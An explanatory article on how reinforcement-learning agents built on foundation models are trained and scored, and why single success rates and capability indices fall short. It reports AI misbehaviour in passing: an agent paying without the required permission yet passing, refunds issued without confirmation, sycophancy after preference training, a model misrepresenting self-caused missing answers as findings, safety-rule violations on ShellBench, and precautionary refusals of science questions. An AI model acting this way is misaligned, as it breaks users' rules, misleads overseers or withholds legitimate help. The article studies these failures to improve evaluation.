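# Evaluating reinforcement-learning agents built on foundation models: why narrow metrics fall short

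## The parts of these agents and how they are scored

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For most of the field's history, researchers applied it to small, purpose-built systems that played games or moved simulated robots. They now also apply it to foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, such as text and images, and reused for many tasks. Many of the resulting systems are agents. An agent here consists of one or more models, the tools, and the software that connects them, which together observe, decide and act. Developers usually evaluate an agent by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes.

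One hypothetical agent is a booking assistant that reads the user's screen and can call calendar and payment tools. Its developer trained it partly on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

### The loop and the objective

At each step the assistant receives an observation, such as a screenshot or a reply from the calendar tool. It then picks an action using its policy, the rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. Here the policy is a neural network. The environment (the website, the calendar, the bank, the user) changes in response and supplies the next observation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe this as a partially observable decision process, because the agent observes only part of the environment's full state. For instance, the assistant receives an image of a clinic's booking page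 but has no view of the clinic's database.

The full record of one attempt is a trajectory. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write it as an instruction u followed by alternating actions and observations:

trajectory = {u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)}

Each action includes the model's written reasoning as well as its click or tool call. One attempt is also called an episode, and the episode's return is the sum of the rewards collected along the way. Textbook versions discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about a twentieth of an immediate one. Work on language-model agents often drops the discount and gives a single reward at the end, as *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) does for a tool-calling agent. The objective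 is then short:

J(θ) = E[R(trajectory)]

Here θ is the set of the policy's adjustable parameters, R is the reward for a whole trajectory, and E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces.

To raise J, the training algorithm samples attempts and shifts probability towards the better ones. Xi and colleagues use a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the booking assistant tries an errand eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or roughly +1.7, and each failing attempt gets about −0.6. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that applies this weight to every token the model produced in the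 attempt. A careless step in a passing attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that made it pass. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from comparing them.

### Where the foundation model sits

The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour et al., 2025) sorts the uses of foundation models in reinforcement learning into three roles: agent, planner and reward.

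In the agent role, the foundation model is the policy itself. The GLAM system, for example, uses reinforcement learning to tune a language model that navigates text environments. The booking assistant's model also has this role.

A foundation model can also support a policy by planning or perceiving. In the robot system SayCan, a language model proposes sub-goals one at a time, and separate robot skills carry them out. A separate network may handle perception, even within a single product. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for agents that run on a user's computer, in which an image encoder of about 1.8 billion parameters converts pictures into tokens for a much larger language model.

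A foundation model can supply the reward used to train another policy. Eureka uses GPT-4 to write the code for a reward function, while other systems use a vision-language model to score or compare outcomes directly.

The foundation model's role matters for evaluation because its errors have different effects in different roles. A planner's mistake can leave a competent policy pursuing the wrong sub-goal. A mistaken reward is worse in one respect, because training moves the policy towards the mistake, and if the same model also grades the final test, the score will not reflect it.

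### Four features that make these agents complex

An agent with multimodal perception works from images or sound as well as text. Training has to connect what is on the screen to what the agent should do. Muse Glimmer's encoder emits one visual token for each cell of 28 by 28 pixels. Its developers kept the encoder frozen throughout training, so reinforcement learning could change how the language model used those tokens but not what they contained. An agent can fail by misreading the picture, or by reading it correctly and then acting badly. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) reports both failures in GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when it played Atari games without further training. In *Venture*, the model failed to pick out the small pink square that represented the player. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it correctly named the goal, fetching a key, but repeatedly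 mistimed the movements.

Tool use widens the set of possible actions. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's actions into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and structured actions, which look something up or change something. The policy must learn which tool to call, when, and with what arguments, and a wrong call can have effects that a wrong sentence does not. Software catches some of these errors. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, trying to pay with a card missing from the customer's profile returns an error message. But the software does not check the airline's baggage allowance. The agent has to work out the number of paid bags from the written rules, and the booking tool accepts whatever number it enters.

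Preference feedback provides a training signal when no program can decide whether an answer is good. People, or another model, compare two answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They usually model the probability that answer A beats answer B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company engaged crowd workers for this kind of comparison. One added risk is that the policy learns to produce answers the judge prefers even when they aren't good. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 7B agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after its preference stage, and that later reinforcement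 learning did not undo the rise. Training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs built by a simpler heuristic.

The remaining feature is a long horizon. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. A single reward at the end of such an attempt gives very little information about which calls helped. Agents also fail differently on these tasks than on short ones. Those tested could operate the software well enough, but they dropped constraints stated at the start, missed messages that arrived midway and guessed where they should have asked the user. Under 7% of their effort went to finding and repairing their own errors.

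### How developers train such an agent

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model learns to predict text, and sometimes images, from an enormous collection of documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of its training pipeline, so it is a useful reference even though the result is a language model and not a complete agent. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. About 47 of those days went on pretraining and two shorter continuations of it, one on selected mathematics, code and reasoning data and one on long documents. The stages described below took the other nine days.

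The next stage is supervised tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. These include questions with good answers and, for an agent, whole trajectories with correct tool calls. The examples increasingly come from simulation. For Muse Glimmer, Meta generated fictional people, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of email, calendar entries and messages, then recorded a stronger model doing errands for them. The simulated tools accept the same arguments and return the same formats as the real ones.

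Preference training comes next. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A program runs the unit tests, compares the answer with a known one, or inspects the state of a simulated calendar, then returns the reward. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on small-budget training, Verma (2026) writes that supervised tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste with a learned judge scoring the output, and this last stage teaches judgement with a program scoring it.

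In practice, the training stages overlap. Muse Glimmer, for example, has no separate preference stage. After supervised tuning, it learns from a larger model's token-by-token guidance on its own attempts. Its reinforcement learning then combines reward models, programmatic checks and task success, with penalties for sharing more of the user's information than a task needs. A test of task completion therefore measures the joint effect of several different training signals.

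### One errand, from screenshot to score

The user tells the booking assistant, "Book the first physiotherapy slot next week that fits my calendar, and pay the deposit with my debit card." The developer has added a standing rule that the assistant must ask before spending money.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. The model only produces text. To make a payment, it writes a line naming the payment tool, an amount and a card, and the harness makes the payment and sends the receipt back to the model. In the tests in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a server inside a virtual desktop performs the agent's clicks, typing and dragging. The same model can do better or worse in a different harness, so a score applies to the whole agent rather than to the model alone.

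The harness sends the model the request, the rule, a description of each tool and a screenshot of the clinic's page. The page offers Tuesday at 9:00, Wednesday at 14:00 and Thursday at 11:30. The assistant checks the calendar, finds a meeting on Tuesday morning and selects Wednesday. The page now shows a $40 deposit. The assistant asks the user for permission. When the user says yes, it calls the payment tool with the amount and the debit card, and adds the appointment to the calendar. It then tells the user the time and the price.

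Now a grader takes over. A grader is the code, person or model that decides whether an attempt passed. Suppose that this one follows the design of τ-bench, where the reward is a product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The value of r_action is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome that the test's designers recorded in advance. For the errand, that means one booking on Wednesday, one payment of $40 from the debit card, one new calendar entry and no other changes. The value of r_output is 1 only if the assistant's messages contain the required information, here the time and the price. Failing either check makes the whole score 0.

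| Attempt | What the assistant does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asks, pays by debit card, books Wednesday, reports time and price | 1 |
| B | Same as A, but pays without asking | 1 |
| C | Same as A, but pays by credit card | 0 |
| D | Stops at the first page | 0 |

Attempt B breaks the developer's rule but still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in their benchmark an agent can break the rules by issuing a refund without the customer's explicit confirmation and still score 1. They accept this because the check is fast and objective. The check also requires carefully written tasks. If the user had not named a card, two sensible attempts could have left the database in different states, so Yao and colleagues rewrote their instructions until each led to a single outcome. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and rechecked those that agents rarely or never passed.

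Other graders use different criteria. AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps by writing programs, uses unit tests that check for both task completion and unintended changes, according to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* gives partial credit, using an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, so attempts like C and D receive different scores. In the benchmark's June 2026 results, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks outright but had an average partial score of 54.8%.

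The success rate, also written pass@1, is the share of single attempts that the grader marks as passed. If the assistant tries 200 errands once each and passes 130, its success rate is 65%. Yao and colleagues use the success rate as their main measure. They also use a stricter one, pass^k, which is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed.

When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, with no discount, the expected return J is the probability of passing. For an agent trained on such a reward, the success rate under the same kind of grader therefore measures the quantity that training optimized. The success rate is then a good test of whether training worked, but anything the grader leaves out, like the question in attempt B, may be missing from both training and evaluation.

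### What agent papers inherited from games

Researchers in classic deep reinforcement learning reported results as average return, usually on Atari games or on simulated bodies learning to walk. The policy took thousands of small steps in a simulator that researchers could restart at will, and the score came from the game. Sasso and colleagues reprint typical figures for Rainbow, a well-known game-playing agent. After 25 million steps of training, it averaged 32 points in *Freeway*, against 29.6 for a human player, and 544 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 4,753. Scores from different games aren't comparable, so papers printed long tables with a row for each game.

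Today's agent papers still report scores in a table, but mostly as percentages instead of points. Muse Glimmer's scorecard has 28 rows, covering tasks from banking conversations to office software, with one number for nearly every benchmark. The exceptions are the two privacy and security tests, which each have a measure of harm and a measure of usefulness.

Xi and colleagues observe that most evaluations of agents tuned by reinforcement learning still take place in the training environment, sometimes on the same tasks. This was reasonable for Atari, where the only aim was to play a game such as *Freeway* well. But a booking assistant trained on one simulated clinic will have to deal with other clinics, whose pages and payment forms differ.

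## What one success rate says, and the case for and against relying on it

The booking assistant's 65% is an average over 200 errands:

p̂ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Here N is the number of tasks, and xᵢ is 1 for a pass on task i and 0 for a failure. The average estimates the chance that this agent, running in this harness, will pass this grader's check on another task from the same source. Changing the task source, harness or grader changes what the average estimates, even if the model stays the same.

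Any of these changes can alter the success rate substantially. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the video game *Slay the Spire* at base difficulty and 17% at the hardest setting, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The harness also affected scores in ShellBench, a test of everyday errands summarised in UA.News's *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness, Pi, and 38.1% in another, Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code.

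Scoring rules can matter even more. The older Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a precaution. When the testing company Vals AI ran it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, another Claude model answered the ones it refused. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with those answers included, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

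An average also hides how success varies between kinds of errand. Suppose 150 of the 200 errands involve an ordinary booking form and 50 involve an insurance claim. An assistant that passes 98 ordinary errands and 32 insurance claims scores 65%, and so does one that passes 130 ordinary errands and fails every insurance claim. That difference matters to a patient who needs to file a claim.

The average also doesn't show whether a task that passed once would pass again. A payment from the wrong card and an abandoned page both score zero, although only the payment costs the user money. The average doesn't reflect how the agent reached a pass either, which is why the assistant that paid without asking got full marks. It also leaves out cost. TRT Haber reports in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on one version of a combined index from the testing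 firm Artificial Analysis, but GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

### Precision and validity

With 200 errands, the standard error of the 65% is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the usual 95% range runs from roughly 58% to 72%. Running 20,000 errands would narrow the range to less than a point either side. But if all 20,000 take place on one simulated clinic's website, the result is a very precise measurement of how the assistant does on that website only.

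Whether the figure also measures skill at booking appointments is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Testing the agent on more errands on the same site can't answer that question, so the developer would need other evidence, such as results from real clinics.

Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, lists four ways in which an evaluation can lack validity. Its inputs may differ from those the system receives in use. It may take place at one moment and miss changes during training. It may score single answers when the deployed system acts over many steps. Or it may grade only the output, giving full credit to a correct result reached by bad reasoning. Agent benchmarks such as τ-bench largely avoid the single-answer problem because they run a whole task before grading it. The other problems remain, and Stanford AIMS Lab's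 *AI Measurement Science* observes that designers often build benchmarks without formal notions of validity or reliability.

### What agent papers measure

A Stanford-led team counted which properties researchers test when they evaluate agents based on language models. For *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) searched for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or applied such an evaluation. Two reviewers screened 138 papers and agreed on 85% of them, and a third settled the rest. The screening left 84 papers, and the team marked each one yes or no in several categories. One positive answer on a short checklist was enough for a yes.

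| What the paper measured | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Technical performance, such as task success, accuracy or speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance, such as robustness or compliance | 53% |
| Human-centred qualities, such as trust or usability | 30% |
| Economic impact, such as cost savings | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred qualities | 15% |
| Any change over time | 5% |

The checklist's criteria were loose. A paper counted as evaluating safety if it measured failure rates or edge cases, and as including human-centred evaluation even if a language model stood in for the users. The share of papers that tested whether an agent does harm is therefore probably well below 53%.

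Some of the percentages also contradict each other. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found technical metrics in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers. The combined figure should fall between those two, but it is 83%. The human-centred figures have the same problem, at 34% for academic papers, 57% for industry papers and 30% overall. The team may have used different totals for different figures, since a chart in the appendix counts all 138 screened papers. Technical metrics lead by a wide margin in both groups, so the imbalance looks real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

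The count also stops in April 2025, before most of the agents discussed here existed. At least some newer benchmarks cover more. ShellBench, for example, checks safety requirements and runs every task three times.

### The argument in four premises

An imbalance in what papers measure is not yet an objection to success rates. A paper about a new training algorithm has no obvious duty to survey users about trust. The objection needs four premises:

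1. These agents can fail in ways that the final result does not show.
2. A success rate in one domain leaves those failures out or averages them away.
3. The failures vary independently enough of the success rate that it does not predict them.
4. People nevertheless use the success rate to judge whether an agent is ready for use.

If all four are true, people are judging readiness on evidence that can't support the judgement.

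A single success rate can hide failures, and examples are easy to find. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra carry out on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that checked only for a completed experiment and a written result would have passed this work.

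Averaging can hide even a very large failure. Counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its GPQA Diamond score by almost 38 points, but its overall score on Vals AI's suite fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test of nine language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average, 71.0 out of 100, yet none of the models got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

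Companies and journalists treat scores as evidence of readiness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement supports a claim about efficiency in real knowledge work by citing the model's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* uses benchmark results to advise companies on which model to choose, although it warns that the choice depends heavily on what the company wants done.

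That leaves the independence premise, which is the hardest to establish and the one that defenders of narrow metrics have most reason to reject.

### The case for narrow tests

Many researchers who report a success rate claim only that one training method beat another on the same tasks, not that the agent is ready for use. A narrow test is an advantage for this comparison because, if the model, harness, tasks and grader stay fixed, a difference in score must come from the method or from chance. The cause would be much harder to identify in a broad field trial, with different users and changing websites.

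Even critics of current evaluation compare methods by success rate. Henry compares two training methods on three small models and two kinds of task, with the same computing budget and the same checking program. On coding problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored 48% after training with one method and 44% with the other. This comparison is imprecise because there were only 25 problems, so the gap is a single problem. More problems and repeated training runs would fix that, while a survey of user trust would not.

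Narrow tests are also easy enough to run constantly. A program can check the state of a database after every training run. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, instead relies on human evaluators. They judge every deliverable against work by a paid professional, as the Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That comes closer to measuring what a client cares about, but a developer can't repeat it every few hours during training.

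The broader measures that critics recommend are often less rigorous than the narrow ones. In the review by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, 72% of technical metrics referred to a formal benchmark, but only 18% of human-centred metrics and 12% of economic ones used a validated instrument. An improvised trust questionnaire broadens an evaluation but doesn't necessarily make it more valid.

These arguments support local comparisons. Using a narrow score as a guide to overall quality is justified only if abilities are correlated, so that models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. A single score can then stand in for tests that nobody ran. Psychologists make a similar claim about people when they explain scores on different mental tests by a general factor of intelligence.

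### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies this idea to AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, and Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks in the index at 41. The method assumes that each model m has a single capability, C_m, which Epoch AI compares to a chess player's rating. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The expected score is then

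expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is again the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, goes from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it goes from 25% to 72%.

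A statistical fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best account for all the scores, and it produces a 90% range for each model as well as a central estimate. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

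Real scores scatter around the expected ones, and the fit treats the scatter as noise. It starts from an assumed typical standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for a mid-range score, then uses the data to adjust that figure for each benchmark.

Some evidence suggests that the index captures more than performance on its component tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that, when the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete. The index also fits some results from paid work. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart gave index scores of 169 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. On the Remote Labor Index of November 10, the models at 169 completed 21.3% and 20.8% of 240 freelance projects to a professional standard, and the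 models at 166 completed 17.9% and 17.1%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news report *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026).

This agreement supports the defenders' case, but only weakly. If the freelance results were unrelated to the index, the two models with the highest index scores would still by chance take the top two places among the four one time in six.

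The index also assumes what the defenders need to show, because a fit with one capability per model will always return one, however many separate abilities the models have. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the data with four skills instead, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, which no single scale of difficulty can represent. The post also cites an analysis by Epoch that pointed to more than one dimension even among AI models alone. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can raise a model's score by optimising for particular benchmarks.

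A combined score also depends on which tests it includes. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that responds somewhat to mathematical ability but more to coding ability. The choice of tests can therefore affect how models rank, as the Artificial Analysis index shows. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on one version. Four days later, a new version added some tests and dropped one on which models already scored close to the maximum, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. After three more days and two more tests, the models were tied at 53, TRT Haber reports.

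### Models that tie on the index

A sharper test of the independence premise is to take models with nearly equal index scores and compare them on another measure. Epoch has done this with tasks from its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received about the same context as a new employee, plus a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help. Graders then checked the results against the standards for staff.

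Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were three points apart on the index and both met 65% of the requirements, which fits the defenders' case. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two successor models in November, when they topped the index and were roughly tied on it. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, a gap that does not fit the defenders' case. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

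Suppose the 17-point gap between the two models is again an average over 11 tasks, and that the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average would be about 7.5 points, and the 95% range would run from roughly 2 to 32. So the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and it comes from one organisation with its own preferences in charts and research.

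Other tests favour GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that it scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. IBTimes UK notes in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Astra also led by 13.5 points in the humanoid robot test. A buyer who knew only that the models tied on the index could not have predicted which would be better at any of these jobs.

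Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the September pair, have a longer record. Most of the benchmark figures below come from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which includes only results from comparable test conditions.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 169 | Mantell and Stewart |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 52.6% | 64.6% | Journal du Net |
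| AutomationBench | 31.4% | 41.4% | Journal du Net |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 20.8% | Welingelichte Kringen |
| Epoch's own work | 65% | 65% | Hong and colleagues |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Journal du Net |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.0% | 57.2% | Journal du Net |

Under the index formula, three extra index points should add between 6 and 16 percentage points on a mid-range benchmark with a slope between 0.08 and 0.21. GPT-6 Astra's leads of 10 and 12 points in the table are therefore about what a single general factor predicts, but that factor doesn't predict its deficit of nearly 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. However, if each model's score has a standard deviation of 10 points around its expected value, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Both that deficit and the 17-point gap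 in Epoch's own work could then be ordinary noise.

Both sides can therefore cite the same data. A 17-point departure from the expected score matters little to someone tracking progress over several years, but it may be the most useful fact available to a company choosing between two agents this month. Some of what counts as noise in the index may also be a lasting difference in skill.

Correlations across all models also overstate how well a score separates the best ones. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.9 across all models. Among leading models with only a fifth of the overall spread on the first ability, the correlation drops to about 0.38, if the relationship is otherwise the same. A success rate that reliably distinguishes a 2024 model from a 2026 one may be little help in predicting which of two current models is better at a different job.

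The general factor is even less useful for predicting conduct. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. A correlation among such benchmarks can justify inferring skill at mathematics from skill at coding, but not inferring that an agent will ask before spending the user's money. ShellBench suggests that success and safety are only loosely related. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts and in about 10% of those with a generally correct result.

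Understanding what a user wants may be another partly separate quality. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but often wrong about what the user wanted. This is an impression, not a measurement, but many benchmarks would have trouble detecting such a fault. For example, τ-bench's instructions each allow only one outcome, which makes grading fair but removes most of the need to interpret unclear requests.

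The independence premise therefore holds only in part. A success rate helps predict other abilities, especially when the models differ greatly in strength. It poorly predicts differences between models of similar strength, and there is little reason to expect it to predict whether an agent follows rules.

Even a valid score needs a threshold before it can support a decision to use an agent. Hong and colleagues call 65% on their tasks a failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned every one of those pieces of work from an employee. They also describe a case where a narrow test was enough, because Epoch tested the model on the same job it later gave it. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it in its daily work.

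## Generalisation: results inside and outside the training environment

Epoch AI's chart test matched the job, but a booking assistant trained on one simulated clinic has to generalise to other sites. Researchers use "generalise" for at least three different claims.

### Three claims under one name

The weakest claim about generalisation is that an agent can do new tasks in the environment where it trained. For example, the assistant trains on 2,000 errands at the simulated clinic, and the developer tests it on 200 others that use the same pages and tools. A stronger claim is that the agent can do harder tasks in that environment, such as errands that involve two calendars and an insurance form when training covered only simple bookings. The strongest claim is that it can do tasks in held-out environments, where it never trained and where the observations and actions are different. For the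 assistant, these could be a travel site or a file system.

Another clinic's website falls in between, and researchers classify such cases differently. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, count a move from Amazon to eBay as staying within a domain. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, treat an agent that trains on Delta's booking site and then copes with Frontier's as a central example of generalisation. Their survey found papers claiming generality for moving objects around various indoor scenes, for doing so indoors and outdoors, and for web tasks from travel to shopping. They want each paper to state the range its claim covers.

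A success rate from one domain supports the claim about new tasks, provided that none of the test tasks appeared in training. It supports the claim about harder tasks only if the test includes some and reports them separately. It provides no direct evidence about held-out environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about training. Write V(E₀) for a policy's expected score in its training environment E₀. General skill is an average over all the environments the agent might meet:

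J = E[V(E)], with E drawn from p(E)

Training on more tasks inside E₀ improves V(E₀) but does not, in general, optimise J. Testing on more tasks inside E₀ does not help to estimate J either, as with the 20,000 errands on one clinic's website.

Game researchers faced a simpler version of this problem years ago, when an agent could score well by memorising a route. In 2018 OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels, so that researchers could train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and the gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew. But every level had the same controls and the same kind of images, so this method tests agents on new tasks, not in held-out environments.

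Language-model agents can do well on new tasks. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in a fictional world, then tested them in newly generated worlds whose facts were not in their training data. The agents matched their training score in a new world of the same size and did slightly worse in one ten times larger. They searched the new worlds in the same way as the training world, so the result is mainly evidence of generalisation to new tasks, although the paper describes these worlds as unseen environments.

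Results on harder tasks are more mixed. Xi and colleagues divided tasks into easy and hard by how often an untrained model solved them. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, training a 7-billion-parameter model only on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on easy tasks scored 76.9 overall, but 97.6 on easy tasks and 49.4 on hard ones.

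Harder tasks can also separate models that score similarly on easier ones. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) built harder versions of existing benchmark environments, and success rates fell in all 18 comparisons. On Claw-Eval-Live, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 86.67% to 28.57% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 82.86% to 5.71%, which widened the gap between them from less than 4 points to almost 23.

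### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi and colleagues studied held-out environments using five text-based ones: WebShop; TextCraft; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; ALFWorld, where it does household chores by typing commands; and BabyAI, where it moves around a grid. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested each in all five, averaging scores over eight attempts per task. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so their scores are probably not pure success rates.

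The held-in difference is the score after training minus the score before, in the training environment. The held-out difference is the same subtraction in each of the other four environments, averaged. For the 3B model trained on WebShop, the figures are:

| Tested in | Before training | After training on WebShop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 15.30 | 87.86 | +72.56 |
| SearchQA | 23.66 | 25.84 | +2.18 |
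| TextCraft | 14.50 | 18.50 | +4.00 |
| ALFWorld | 13.19 | 23.06 | +9.87 |
| BabyAI | 61.83 | 70.91 | +9.08 |

The held-in difference is 72.56 points. The average held-out difference is (2.18 + 4.00 + 9.87 + 9.08) / 4, or about 6.3 points. This average is imprecise because it is based on only four environments, regardless of how many tasks each contains. Even if they were a random sample of the environments an agent might encounter, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 12 points.

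The other nine training runs show the same imbalance:

| Trained in | 3B held-in | 3B held-out | 7B held-in | 7B held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 3B model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 in other environments. The 7B model gained about 41 and 3.4. A larger gain in the training environment did not reliably predict a larger gain elsewhere. Training on SearchQA gave the 7B model its smallest gain in the training environment but its second-best change in held-out environments.

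The held-out difference is an average, so it can hide failures. Of the 40 held-out results, 12 were declines. Training the 7B model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score by 18.5 points and lowered its ALFWorld score by 9.8. Training it on BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, while its scores on TextCraft and ALFWorld rose slightly.

Xi and colleagues read the trajectories to find out why. The untrained model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into WebShop's search bar. After training on SearchQA, it wrote shorter queries and picked out the relevant details from the results. BabyAI, by contrast, supplies a list of valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list and then struggled in environments without one.

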